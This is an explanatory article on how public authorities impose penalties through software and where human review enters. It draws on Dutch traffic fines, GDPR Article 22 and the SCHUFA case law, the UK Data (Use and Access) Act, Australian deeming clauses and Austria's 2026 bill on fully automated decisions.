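# Automated sanctions and human review of enforcement decisions

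## What an automated sanction is and where a human can enter

An automated sanction is a penalty that a public authority imposes using software to make some or all of the decision. The most familiar example is a speeding fine from a roadside camera, but tax offices also penalise late returns this way, and welfare agencies cut benefits. In some systems nobody looks at the case before the penalty takes effect, while in others an official must first approve what the software proposes. Governments have tended to respond to concerns about automated sanctions by calling for more human involvement. In *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* (2026), De Bellis compared eleven jurisdictions and found a general trend towards stronger human oversight and a wider duty to give reasons.

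### Sanctions, repayments and withdrawn benefits

A sanction is a measure that an authority imposes on someone for breaking a rule, such as a fine, a penalty or a benefit cut. It is defined by the reason for the measure, not by the loss of money. A welfare agency that asks a claimant to repay a €500 overpayment is recovering money, but if it adds €250 because the claimant concealed a job, the extra €250 is a sanction. An agency that stops unemployment benefit because the claimant has found work is applying the conditions of the benefit, but one that cuts the benefit over a missed appointment is imposing a sanction. Software can produce all of these decisions from the same file, sometimes in one letter, and the recipient may have trouble telling them apart.

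Courts distinguish between recovering a benefit and punishing fraud. De Bellis draws on national experts' answers to hypothetical cases. In one case, an algorithm flags a person on unemployment benefit as a possible fraudster, and the person must prove that they were unemployed or repay the benefit and pay a penalty. In Germany, the claimant would bear the burden of proof on the repayment, but the presumption of innocence would apply to the fraud charge, so the prosecution would have to prove it. A claimant with no documents could therefore have to repay the benefit without being punished for fraud.

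Legal labels can mislead here. In Dutch administrative law, the word "sanction" also covers restorative measures, such as an order to end a violation or face periodic penalty payments. According to *De grenzen van de nieuwe boetebevoegdheid van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, the Dutch data protection authority had long held such restorative powers when it gained wider powers to punish in 2016. A fine labelled "administrative" can also still be subject to criminal guarantees. A fine under the Dutch traffic-fines act is administrative in name but counts as a criminal charge under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial, as De Wilde and Nauta (2025) explain in *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften*, the first full evaluation of the act since 1990.

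### One speeding fine, step by step

An enforcement decision consists of several steps. The authority has to detect an event, identify the person responsible, apply the rule, consider any excuse, choose the sanction, notify the person, collect the money and hear a challenge. Software can take over any of these steps and leave the rest to people. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, a study of migration and asylum systems, Palmiotto (2024) found that automation usually takes over parts of a decision and seldom replaces the official entirely. One of her examples is a tool the British Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. When campaigners challenged it as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. That may have been accurate, but the risk level still determined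 how closely an official looked at each applicant.

Dutch speeding fines illustrate the steps well, because the system is large and De Wilde and Nauta describe it in detail. Dutch authorities issued 7.9 million traffic fines in 2024, most for speeding. Suppose a camera catches a passenger car driving 10 km/h over the limit in a town.

About three quarters of all fines under the act, or some six million a year, rest on automatic detection by camera. The photographs go to the Central Judicial Collection Agency (CJIB), where enforcement officers examine each one by hand and impose a fine only if they find that an offence took place. This is the only point at which a human acts before the fine exists, and it makes the ordinary camera fine less automatic than its reputation. *Geautomatiseerde overheidsbesluitvorming* (2018), a Dutch law article, for example, lists number-plate fines among the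 official decisions made without direct human intervention. With millions of photos a year, the value of the check depends heavily on how closely officers can examine each one.

Software identifies whom to fine by linking the number plate to an address, a task simple enough that the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) uses it to explain what an algorithm is. Nobody establishes who was driving, and the fine goes to the car's registered keeper. This is what happens in most cases, since officers stopped the driver in only 6% of them in 2024. A mistake at this step means that the wrong person is fined. Data School's *Algoritmes in Actie* (2026) describes a woman who regularly received parking fines from a city she had never visited, because a dent in another car's plate led scan cars (vehicles that drive around photographing number plates)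 to misread it as hers. She could prove her innocence each time, but the fines kept coming.

Applying the rule means comparing the measured speed with the limit, which is trivial as long as the data are right. In 2024, because of a technical fault, enforcement bodies supplied many records that wrongly marked the road as a *woonerf*, a residential zone with a very low limit. The CJIB counted 20,300 speeding fines in such zones, up from 44 the year before. The authorities later withdrew the fines, but most of the letters had already gone out.

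De Wilde and Nauta note that establishing the conduct is enough at this stage. Unlike a criminal court, the officer need not ask whether the driver had a justification or was to blame. A driver rushing a passenger to hospital gets the same letter as everyone else and has to raise the emergency later.

The officer does not choose the amount either. An annex to the act sets it at €90 for this offence, and the CJIB's system automatically fills in that figure and adds €9 in administrative costs. The letter sent by post contains no evidence, but the keeper can look up the photograph online.

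If the keeper does not pay, the €90 becomes €135 and then €270. Van der Hulst, in *De inningspraktijk bij verkeersboetes, rijp voor verandering*, notes that the increase follows by operation of law, so no official decides on it in the individual case. The CJIB itself asked for a change in the statutory percentages in its position paper *Verkeersboetes en oplopende betalingsproblemen* (2026). People become involved again after the increases. The CJIB offers payment plans, and since 2021 it has telephoned some of those who still have not paid after a second reminder. The Algorithm Register's *Telephone Collection (Wahv)* entry describes a model that predicts for whom a conversation is likely to work. This prediction affects who gets a phone call and has no bearing on who is fined.

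Finally, the keeper can appeal to the public prosecutor, and from there to a court. The keeper cannot appeal a €90 fine beyond that court, because the threshold for a higher appeal is €110. The act obliges the prosecutor to annul a keeper's fine only if someone used the car against the keeper's will and the keeper could not reasonably have prevented it, a business had rented it out for three months or less, or the keeper had already disposed of it. A signed statement from the real driver is not enough, though the prosecutor can also annul a fine that seems unreasonable. In 2023 recipients appealed against just over 6% of fines, and a third of those appeals, or about 2% of all fines, ended in annulment. These figures don't show how many of the fines that nobody appealed contained a mistake.

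It matters whether human review comes before or after the sanction takes effect. An appeal to the prosecutor suspends the duty to pay a speeding fine, so a human can examine the fine after the CJIB has issued it but before the keeper has to pay. Where an objection doesn't suspend the sanction, as can happen with a benefit cut, the person goes without the money during the review.

### Fixed rules and learned models

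Two quite different kinds of software can produce a sanction. With fixed rules, a programmer translates the legal conditions into code. For example, if a passenger car exceeds the speed limit in town by 10 km/h, the sanction is €90. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone with the code and the statute can trace one to the other. Mistakes come from bad data or a bad translation of the law.

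A learned model derives a statistical pattern from records of past cases, which developers supply, and uses it to score new cases. The score is something like a probability that a tax return is fraudulent, based on its resemblance to earlier fraudulent returns. No legislature wrote the pattern down, and the score can be wrong about a particular person even when the model works as its developers intended. An official can check the output of a fixed rule by verifying the facts and the code. An official can't check a high fraud score this way and needs separate evidence about the person to confirm or refute it.

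Most automated sanctions so far have used fixed rules. Speeding fines do, and so do the fines of the Dutch vehicle authority (RDW), which compares the register of number plates every day with the registers of insurance and roadworthiness inspections. Figures on government use of AI support this only indirectly. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations, 167 of them still experimental, and concluded that central government did not yet use AI widely. The court's companion page, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), reports that most of that use was for internal work rather than decisions about citizens. The count is two years old, and the number has probably grown.

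Enforcement agencies that use learned models tend to use them to select whom to investigate or call. Using one to decide the sanction itself is legally risky. In another of De Bellis's hypothetical cases, a data-mining algorithm issues an extra tax bill and a fraud penalty, and the only reason given is the algorithm's output. The experts expected the penalty to be overturned in Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom for lack of reasons, and the extra bill to be overturned in Germany for lack of evidence.

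### Bound and discretionary decisions

Much of the law on automation depends on how much choice the law gives the official. In a bound decision, the law fixes the outcome once the facts are established, as when a clerk applies a fixed tariff. In a discretionary decision, the official may choose whether to act or how severely, as when an inspector can either warn a restaurant or fine it.

A bound decision is easier to automate than a discretionary one, since in principle a computer can calculate it. If software picks the same option every time, nobody exercises the discretion that the law gave to an official. Estonian law comes close to making this distinction a test. According to De Bellis, an authority there may issue an order automatically only if a computer can also verify the conditions for it. Other systems divide cases by outcome. Dutch software pays rent allowance when an application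 meets all the conditions and passes unclear cases to an official. Under the rules of ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme, the system grants permission automatically when its checks raise no alert, but Palmiotto notes that a refusal requires a human. Both schemes automate favourable decisions, so an authority cannot use the same approach to automate sanctions, which are always unfavourable.

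Many sanctions are part bound and part discretionary, and the Dutch courts have disagreed about what follows from this. Verbaan (2016), in *Geautomatiseerd handhaven, zonder automatische verificatie van bijzondere omstandigheden*, discusses a €130 fine against a keeper whose vehicle had no valid inspection, an offence the RDW had found by comparing registers. The amount was fixed, but the act allows officials to fine and does not require them to, so the appeal court reasoned in 2015 that someone must be able to consider special circumstances before the fine goes out. A fully automatic process left no room for that. This mattered in practice because keepers of scrapped cars, or of mopeds lying in pieces in a shed, used to receive a new fine for missing insurance every three months if they had not told the RDW.

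The Supreme Court overturned the ruling in February 2016. It held that neither the text nor the purpose of the act requires someone to look for special circumstances before a fine is imposed. Verbaan found this understandable given the act's history, but observed that the act still requires a competent official to impose the sanction, which at least suggests a preference for individual assessment. In the parliamentary exchange that followed, *Het automatisch opleggen van boetes* (Kooiman and Van der Steur, 2016), the minister saw no reason to change the policy. De Wilde and Nauta report that by 2025 an algorithm generated the data at the RDW, but an enforcement officer always judged whether to impose the fine, even though the Supreme Court had not required an individual assessment.

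### No human, a human who approves, a human on request

Authorities can arrange the human role in roughly three ways. The first is to leave people out, so that the software makes a solely automated decision and no official can reconsider it. Austria comes close to this in De Bellis's tax case, where the tax authority may not review its own automated notice and the recipient has to go to the Federal Fiscal Court.

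Human sign-off requires a person to approve each proposed sanction before it takes effect. For example, the CJIB checks every speeding photograph. Sign-off protects people who would never complain, but it is expensive, and it does little good if the official lacks the time or authority to reject a sanction.

Authorities can also let the software act and bring in a human only if the person objects. The Internal Revenue Service in the United States, for example, has experimented with an AI model for detecting fraud, and a taxpayer who appeals against one of the agency's decisions can reach a human who may explain or quash it. This approach costs far less than checking every decision, because most people do not object, but it does not help someone who pays a wrongful fine without contesting it. IamExpat's *Scan cars issue around 500.000 incorrect parking fines* cites figures from the Dutch data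 protection authority of three to five million scan-car parking fines a year, 10% of them wrongful. People who contest such a fine succeed in 40 to 62% of cases.

Real systems mix these arrangements, and the speeding fine combines sign-off at the start with review on request at the end. All of them raise the legal question of whether a machine may impose a sanction alone and the empirical question of whether requiring a human changes the outcome. In the European Union, the legal answer depends partly on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts solely automated decisions, and partly on each country's administrative law. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows that it is wrong. Whether sign-off protects anyone therefore depends on how often officials change proposed sanctions and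 whether the ones they change were wrong.

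## Article 22 of the GDPR: when a machine may decide alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied throughout the European Union since May 2018, to public authorities as well as companies. Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Fines are not necessary for a contract, and few people would consent to a penalty, so an authority that wants to automate sanctions needs a law that authorises it.

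### The three conditions

The leading case on Article 22 is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The court held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the court read the word broadly. It relied on recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, which gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A fine or a benefit cut clearly qualifies. The late-payment increases on a Dutch traffic fine are harder to classify, since the law imposes them automatically. But software still applies the increase to a particular person, who then owes more money, so on the court's reading this looks like a decision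 too.

The second condition excludes decisions that a human really makes. Because an officer examines the photograph, a Dutch speeding fine falls outside Article 22, provided the examination is more than a formality. Courts have had to decide what counts as real human involvement, notably in cases that Uber drivers brought against the company.

Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling". Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their reliability or behaviour. It is only one kind of automated processing, so a fixed rule that compares two registers is covered too. Article 22 can also apply to decisions that hardly evaluate the person, such as a late-filing penalty based on a date. Recital 71 describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, but the article contains no such limit and a recital cannot add one.

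The third condition is usually easy to meet in sanction cases. A fine creates a debt and a benefit cut takes away an entitlement, so both have legal effects even if the sum is small. The alternative, a "similarly significant" effect, matters more for the steps before a sanction, such as a score that exposes someone to an intrusive investigation.

### A prohibition or a right to object

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 is a right that people must invoke, like the right to object to direct marketing. The text supports this reading, since the article refers to a "right" and appears in the chapter on the rights of data subjects, the people whose data an organisation processes. On that reading, an authority could automate every sanction and assign an official only to the people who complained.

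The other reading is that Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions whether or not anyone complains. European data protection authorities took this view in their joint guidelines. The exceptions are the best argument for this reading. An exception for people who have explicitly consented would serve little purpose if a decision were lawful until someone objected.

Whether Article 22 is a right to object or a prohibition matters a great deal for sanctions, because so few people contest them. A right to object would not help the great majority who, like most recipients of Dutch traffic fines, never appeal, whereas a prohibition requires the authority to have a legal basis before it sends the first letter.

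In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU chose the second reading, holding that Article 22 lays down "a prohibition in principle" that a person does not need to invoke individually. The court dealt with the point in only a few lines, but the rest of the judgment depends on it, because the court went on to treat automated scoring as unlawful unless an exception applies.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

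SCHUFA compares a person with people who have similar characteristics and calculates a score for how likely that person is to repay a loan. It sells these scores to banks and other businesses. A woman whom the judgment calls OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the company what data it held and demanded it erase some entries she considered wrong.

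SCHUFA told OQ her score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores. It refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it.

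The court answered yes for two main reasons. The first was factual: according to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was insufficient. The score therefore played a "determining role" and significantly affected the applicant, even though it was a bank that refused her the loan.

The second reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide that information, and the bank could not provide it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores. Companies could get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

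The court said very little about the word "solely". It observed that scoring is profiling and treated the condition as met. It did not examine how a bank employee considered an application, or whether the employee could have approved it. It relied on the fact that the outcome was nearly always fixed by the time the application reached the bank.

### A fraud flag followed by a signature

Suppose a welfare agency's machine-learning model gives a claimant a high fraud score, and an official then signs a three-month benefit cut. The agency argues that the official made the decision and the model only helped. SCHUFA argued much the same, saying that its customers made the decisions, and so did the British Home Office about its visa tool. Since the SCHUFA judgment, an authority cannot rely on the signature alone to show that a human made the decision.

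The ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks used the score, as Verfassungsblog (2023) noted, so whether a fraud flag counts as the decision depends on what officials do with it. If they cut the benefit in 980 of 1,000 flagged cases with nothing in the file except the score, it very probably does. If the flag only opens an investigation, and investigators find proof of fraud in 300 cases and close the other 700, the sanctions rest on the proof, though the flag still influences whom the agency investigates.

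A high rate of agreement is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the machine decided. If the model is very accurate, officials who check bank statements and employment records before signing might also agree with it 98% of the time without relying on it. A court would need to examine the files to see what information the officials had and whether they would have reached the same result without the score.

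However, SCHUFA involved three parties, and the court worried about a gap in protection because one company held the information and another made the final decision. A welfare agency that runs its own model holds both the model and the file, so it can explain its decisions. This weakens the second argument for treating the flag as the decision, but not the first. If a contractor or another public body calculates the scores and sends them to a municipality, the case closely resembles SCHUFA.

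A flag that automatically suspends payments is a simpler case. Software stops the money, which affects the claimant at once, and a signature on the formal sanction three weeks later doesn't change that.

If the flag counts as the decision, the agency needs a law that authorises it, and a law on the use of scores may not be enough. German law regulated how businesses could use credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it covered creating them. An agency could face the same problem if a statute lets officials consult risk scores but does not cover the model that produces them.

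### What the authority has to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. The customer wanted to know why, but the agency invoked its trade secrets.

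The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data to reach that result. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it, and neither would a detailed account of every step in the calculation. The court suggested that it might be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. For a benefit sanction, this could mean telling a claimant that the software would have imposed no cut if it had recorded one missed appointment instead of two. The explanation is harder to produce for a learned model, because a small change in one factor may have different effects depending on all the others.

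Trade secrets do not automatically defeat the request. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. The judges also held that national law cannot exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This matters to authorities that buy their software, because the supplier may object to disclosure.

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people access to their data and, for automated decisions under Article 22, to meaningful information about the logic involved. An authority that adds a genuine human decision may therefore not have to provide this information about the logic. It will usually still have to give reasons for a sanction under administrative law, but those reasons may not explain why the model selected the claimant.

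### Authorisation by law

Article 22(2)(b) lets authorities automate sanctions if an EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable measures to protect the people affected. Recital 71 mentions monitoring and preventing fraud and tax evasion as purposes for such a law.

The text leaves some doubt about which measures a law authorising automation must include. Article 22(3) guarantees the rights to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision, but only when the automation is based on a contract or consent. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a law authorising automation must provide at least the same three rights. Relying on recital 71, it added that the law must require the body using the system to choose appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, keep the risk of error low, correct inaccurate data, secure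 the data and prevent discrimination.

Article 22 allows an authority to let software issue the penalty without prior human approval and bring in an official only if the person asks, as long as the official can really intervene. The article does not expressly require the authority to suspend the sanction while the person waits for that review.

A law that authorises automated decisions does not displace the rest of the GDPR. The court held that these decisions must also respect the general principles in Article 5, including accuracy, and have a lawful basis under Article 6. A tax office that automatically fines people based on outdated records can't defend itself by citing a statute that permits automatic fines. Article 22(4) also restricts decisions based on sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or religion. Without the person's explicit consent, such decisions need a law that serves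 a substantial public interest and contains specific safeguards. This restriction can matter a good deal for disability and sickness benefits, where the relevant facts are often medical.

The Netherlands uses the exception in Article 40 of its act implementing the GDPR, the *Uitvoeringswet AVG*, which lifts the prohibition for automated decisions that are necessary to comply with a legal obligation or carry out a task in the public interest, provided they are not based on profiling. A fixed penalty for a late tax return easily qualifies, because the software only compares dates and applies a tariff. Article 40 does not cover a sanction based on a learned model's fraud score, so a Dutch authority would need another, more specific law to impose one without human involvement.

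This line between rules and profiles makes sense, given how hard a score is to check. The Dutch clause is less convincing on safeguards. Under Article 22, the authorising law should itself lay down suitable measures, but Article 40 largely requires the organisation making the decision to take them. It specifies the three rights for decisions by private organisations but not for those by administrative authorities. People can normally challenge an authority's decision through the general objection procedure, in which an official reconsiders the case, and this probably provides the human intervention that SCHUFA requires. But the clause has no specific safeguards on error rates or statistical methods, so these have to come from other legislation or from the authority itself.

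### Companies and criminal penalties

Article 22 protects only natural persons. If a tax office automatically fines a baker for a late return, she can rely on Article 22 if she trades in her own name, but not if the fine is addressed to her limited company, even if she is the only shareholder and does all the work. The same applies to a leasing company that receives a traffic fine as the registered keeper of a car. Companies have to look for protection in administrative law, which doesn't usually depend on whether the recipient is a human being.

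Criminal penalties may fall outside the GDPR. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs how competent authorities use personal data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute criminal offences or to carry out criminal penalties. It works through national legislation, and its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and provides appropriate safeguards.

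For someone facing an automated sanction, the two rules lead to similar results. Article 11 makes explicit what the court had to settle for Article 22 in SCHUFA. It prohibits solely automated decisions unless a law authorises them, and that law must provide at least a right to human intervention. It contains no exceptions for contracts or consent, which would make little sense in law enforcement. It covers legal effects only if they are adverse, but that limit doesn't exclude penalties.

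Deciding which rule applies can be difficult. EU law has its own concept of a criminal offence for the purposes of the directive, so an administrative label does not decide the question here either. The answer also depends on which authority processes the data and for what purpose, so a police force pursuing an offence and a welfare agency cutting a benefit can use very similar software under different rules.

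### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. The proposed text, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), is no longer worded as a right. Instead, it allows a decision to be "based solely on automated processing" only in the three situations the article already lists. It also changes the contract exception so that a company could automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

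The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The tone does change, but "may only where" still prohibits everything outside the exceptions, and it arguably states the result of SCHUFA more clearly than the present wording. The new rule on contracts would make a practical difference to banks and online platforms, but almost none to authorities imposing sanctions, because the Commission did not change the exception for decisions authorised by law.

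The governments of the member states negotiate such proposals in the Council, and their first draft, of 20 February 2026, removed the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the deletion and recommended that nobody reopen the article. By April, however, a second draft contained a new version of Article 22. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a statement in the German parliament's lobby register, complained that this version was practically the same as the current law and would do nothing to remove the existing obstacles to automated decisions.

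In a further draft from June, the Council of the EU (2026) reworded the article again. The new wording appears to restore the right not to be subject to automated decisions, while keeping the clarification that a contract decision can be automated even if a human could take it. The exception for authorisation by law is again unchanged. The draft leaves corresponding changes to the Law Enforcement Directive for later.

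The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has its own position, which is expected in February 2027 according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). In March 2026 the heads of government had asked for agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of the year, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus-Pakete zur Vereinfachung der Rechtsvorschriften* (2026), but this one will miss that deadline. As of December 2026, the existing Article 22 therefore still applies, and the wording of any replacement is undecided.

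### The United Kingdom's permission rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including Article 22, in domestic law after leaving the EU, but has since loosened the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. Under these, an organisation may generally make significant decisions by machine alone as long as it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

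The old restriction still applies mainly to sensitive data. Suppose an agency automatically cuts a benefit because its records show that the claimant missed an appointment. Under the new rule, data protection law doesn't require a statute specifically authorising the agency to automate this decision. If the software also relies on the claimant's medical records, the agency needs either explicit consent or a legal basis that meets stricter conditions, including a substantial public interest. In both cases, the agency still needs a statutory power to cut the benefit.

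The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, so a decision still counts as solely automated if an official signs it unread. The consequences are milder than in the EU, however. If a court finds that an official's approval of a sanction was nominal, an EU authority without an authorising law has acted unlawfully from the start. A British authority may have acted lawfully, provided it didn't use sensitive data and gave the person the required information and a way to reach a human. The Act also allows ministers to specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful.

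## National administrative law: which official acts need a human

National administrative law may forbid an automated decision even when it complies with the GDPR. Administrative law governs official decisions, including who may take them, what form they need and when a court can set them aside. It protects companies as well as individuals. Countries differ mainly in when they require a human. Austria has required one for every written decision, Germany requires one wherever the official has a choice, and Sweden leaves the matter to the authority.

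### Whether a decision needs a human mind

Austria's General Administrative Procedure Act (AVG) has had one of the strictest rules. Under section 18(3), an official must approve every written decision, and Austrian lawyers take "official" to mean a human being. The requirement applies even when a computer produces thousands of notices. According to Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to a 2026 government bill that relaxes the rule, a notice that nobody has approved has no legal effect.

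The Austrian constitution does not demand this. In 1987 the Constitutional Court upheld provisions on computer-generated penal orders. It held that a decision needs no signature and need not be traceable to a particular person's thinking. But the authority named on the decision must really have caused it, and must be able to exert a "determining influence" on the automated process. A data centre that issued fines in an authority's name without the authority's involvement would fail this test. In 1980 the same court had said that a computer's output can express an authority's will if an official approves the printout, or if the authority approves a program that leaves its operators no choice. Parliament was therefore free to make exceptions to section 18(3), and did so for tax notices and the broadcasting contribution.

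An Australian court came close to the opposite view in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A tax official typed some details into a program that generated a standard letter. The letter told Mr Pintarich that he could settle his tax debt, including interest, by paying about A$839,000. He paid, but the tax office then demanded further interest, explaining that nobody had decided to waive it. Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They reasoned that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it, and that the mental process was missing here. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He argued that the legal idea of a decision must change as technology changes how authorities decide, and that people must be able to rely on official letters.

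The majority's reasoning could help or hurt someone who receives a penalty. The recipient might argue that a fine was never legally imposed if no official thought about it. But Australia's main statute on judicial review also depends on there being a decision, so the same argument could prevent the recipient from using that statute to go to court, though there are other routes.

Australian legislation usually avoids the problem with a deeming clause, a provision that treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats each result as the head's own decision. Section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 is a similar provision for the immigration minister. The output is then valid and open to challenge even though no person considered the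 case.

A deeming clause settles who is responsible for the decision, but it doesn't make the program suitable for the task. Section 6A doesn't require a test phase or a notice telling the claimant that a computer decided, and it doesn't restrict automation to decisions where the law leaves the official no choice. If the statute does give the official a choice, the clause attributes the result to someone who never made that choice. This happened when software cancelled job seekers' payments after parliament had given officials discretion. The Migration Act is a little more cautious, since its section 495B lets the minister replace a computer's decision with a more favourable one if the program was not working correctly.

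These clauses are scattered across many federal statutes, and Australia has no general law on when an authority may automate. In 2023, the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful scheme for recovering welfare debts, recommended a law that would give people a clear route to review and let independent experts inspect the business rules and algorithms. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, will have to describe in their privacy policies how they use personal information in certain automated decisions. This change does not give people a right to a human decision.

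### The Austrian bill

Austria has chosen to regulate automation in its general procedure act. The government bill, *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert wird* (Parlament Österreich), adds a section 18a under which certain decisions no longer need human approval.

Under section 18a, the highest authority in each field, such as a federal minister, selects by regulation which matters can be automated. If it hasn't done so, the authority that handles the cases can select them itself. A statute on a particular subject can also permit automation directly or rule it out. The matter must be suitable in view of the facts, the legal questions and the state of technology. Decisions based on sensitive data must also meet the GDPR's stricter conditions. The explanatory notes describe the obvious candidate as a mass procedure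 in which the law largely fixes the outcome and an official would work from a form or submitted documents. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, mentioned fee notices and general subsidies, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026).

The bill concerns decisions that no official examines and confirms before they are issued. A decision still counts as fully automated if an official typed in the data or if officials check a sample of the results afterwards. If software only writes a draft, section 18(3) continues to apply and, according to the notes, an official should check the content thoroughly before approving it.

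#### Control before and during use

The authority must keep a determining influence on the process, as the Constitutional Court required in 1987. The bill translates this into four minimum conditions:

- The system must be sufficiently traceable in technical terms.
- A competent authority must have tested it before use and documented the test.
- The authority must be able to intervene in the process.
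- It must carry out continuing checks that keep the decisions lawful and allow it to recall faulty ones in time.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet when the rules are fixed. Suppose a city charges €40 for a resident's parking permit and €20 if the applicant is over 65. By approving the program, the head of the office settles the result for every possible applicant, so each notice can count as the authority's own will.

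According to the notes, a learned model is different because often nobody can predict or reconstruct a particular result, and legally irrelevant factors may influence it unnoticed. For such systems, the authority must also be able to trace the training data, and only a documented test can show with sufficient certainty that the results follow the law. As a rule, the system must not keep changing how it reaches results while in use. If the law changes, the authority must adapt and retest the system and get an official to approve it again.

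The standard of traceability is nevertheless generous, and the government has in effect fitted it to the technology it wants to permit. According to the notes, learned models must be able to meet the standard, since using them would otherwise be practically impossible. The authority needs only enough information to make a well-founded forecast of the system's results. Such a forecast can establish that a model is right in 98 of 100 cases, but the other two people can't learn from it why they received a wrong decision.

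Each notice must carry an electronic official signature, the authority's name, the date and a statement that the decision is fully automated. The authority must also announce on its website which matters it automates and explain the logic involved. It may automate only proceedings that begin after this announcement. The notes mention a plain-language summary with each decision, but the bill does not require one.

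The consequences of a breach depend on which requirement the authority failed to meet. If no regulation or statute permits automation of the matter, or the signature is missing, there is no decision. If the authority skipped the test phase or the announcement, the decision is unlawful but still takes effect. A recipient who doesn't object by the deadline is bound by it.

#### Objection and recall

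Outside penal cases, the recipient has two weeks to lodge a written objection (*Vorstellung*), without having to give reasons or allege a mistake. The objection cancels the decision as if it had never existed, and a human must approve any new one. This goes well beyond the human intervention that SCHUFA requires, because the recipient owes nothing under the old decision while waiting. Formally, the recipient also doesn't have to persuade an official to depart from the automated result, although the official can still see it.

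After the objection period ends, the authority can cancel or change the decision on its own initiative until two months after issuing it. It needs no proof of an error and can change the decision to the recipient's disadvantage, though it must preserve acquired rights as far as possible. The government describes this as an emergency brake for a fault that may have affected thousands of cases. If an error like the wrongly coded Dutch *woonerf* zones were discovered after six weeks, an authority could withdraw the whole batch of decisions without examining every file.

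The Austrian bar association, ÖRAK, thought this went too far. In its *Stellungnahme* (2026), a comment on an earlier draft, it accepted the need for an emergency brake but pointed out that Austrian authorities could previously reopen a final decision only for particularly serious errors. Someone might, for example, have spent a subsidy in good faith before the authority reclaimed it. The concern is smaller for sanctions, because a recall will more often cancel a penalty than raise it, and the power does not apply in penal cases.

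#### Penal orders

In administrative penal proceedings, the bill limits full automation to two kinds of shortened procedure, both of which often start with a camera image. A penal order (*Strafverfügung*) imposes a fine on a named suspect. An anonymous penal order (*Anonymverfügung*) goes to someone who probably knows who committed the offence, typically the keeper of a car. Authorities issued about 5.8 million anonymous orders in 2024, according to the bill's impact assessment (Parlament Österreich's *Vorblatt*), so these orders could become by far the largest use of the new power.

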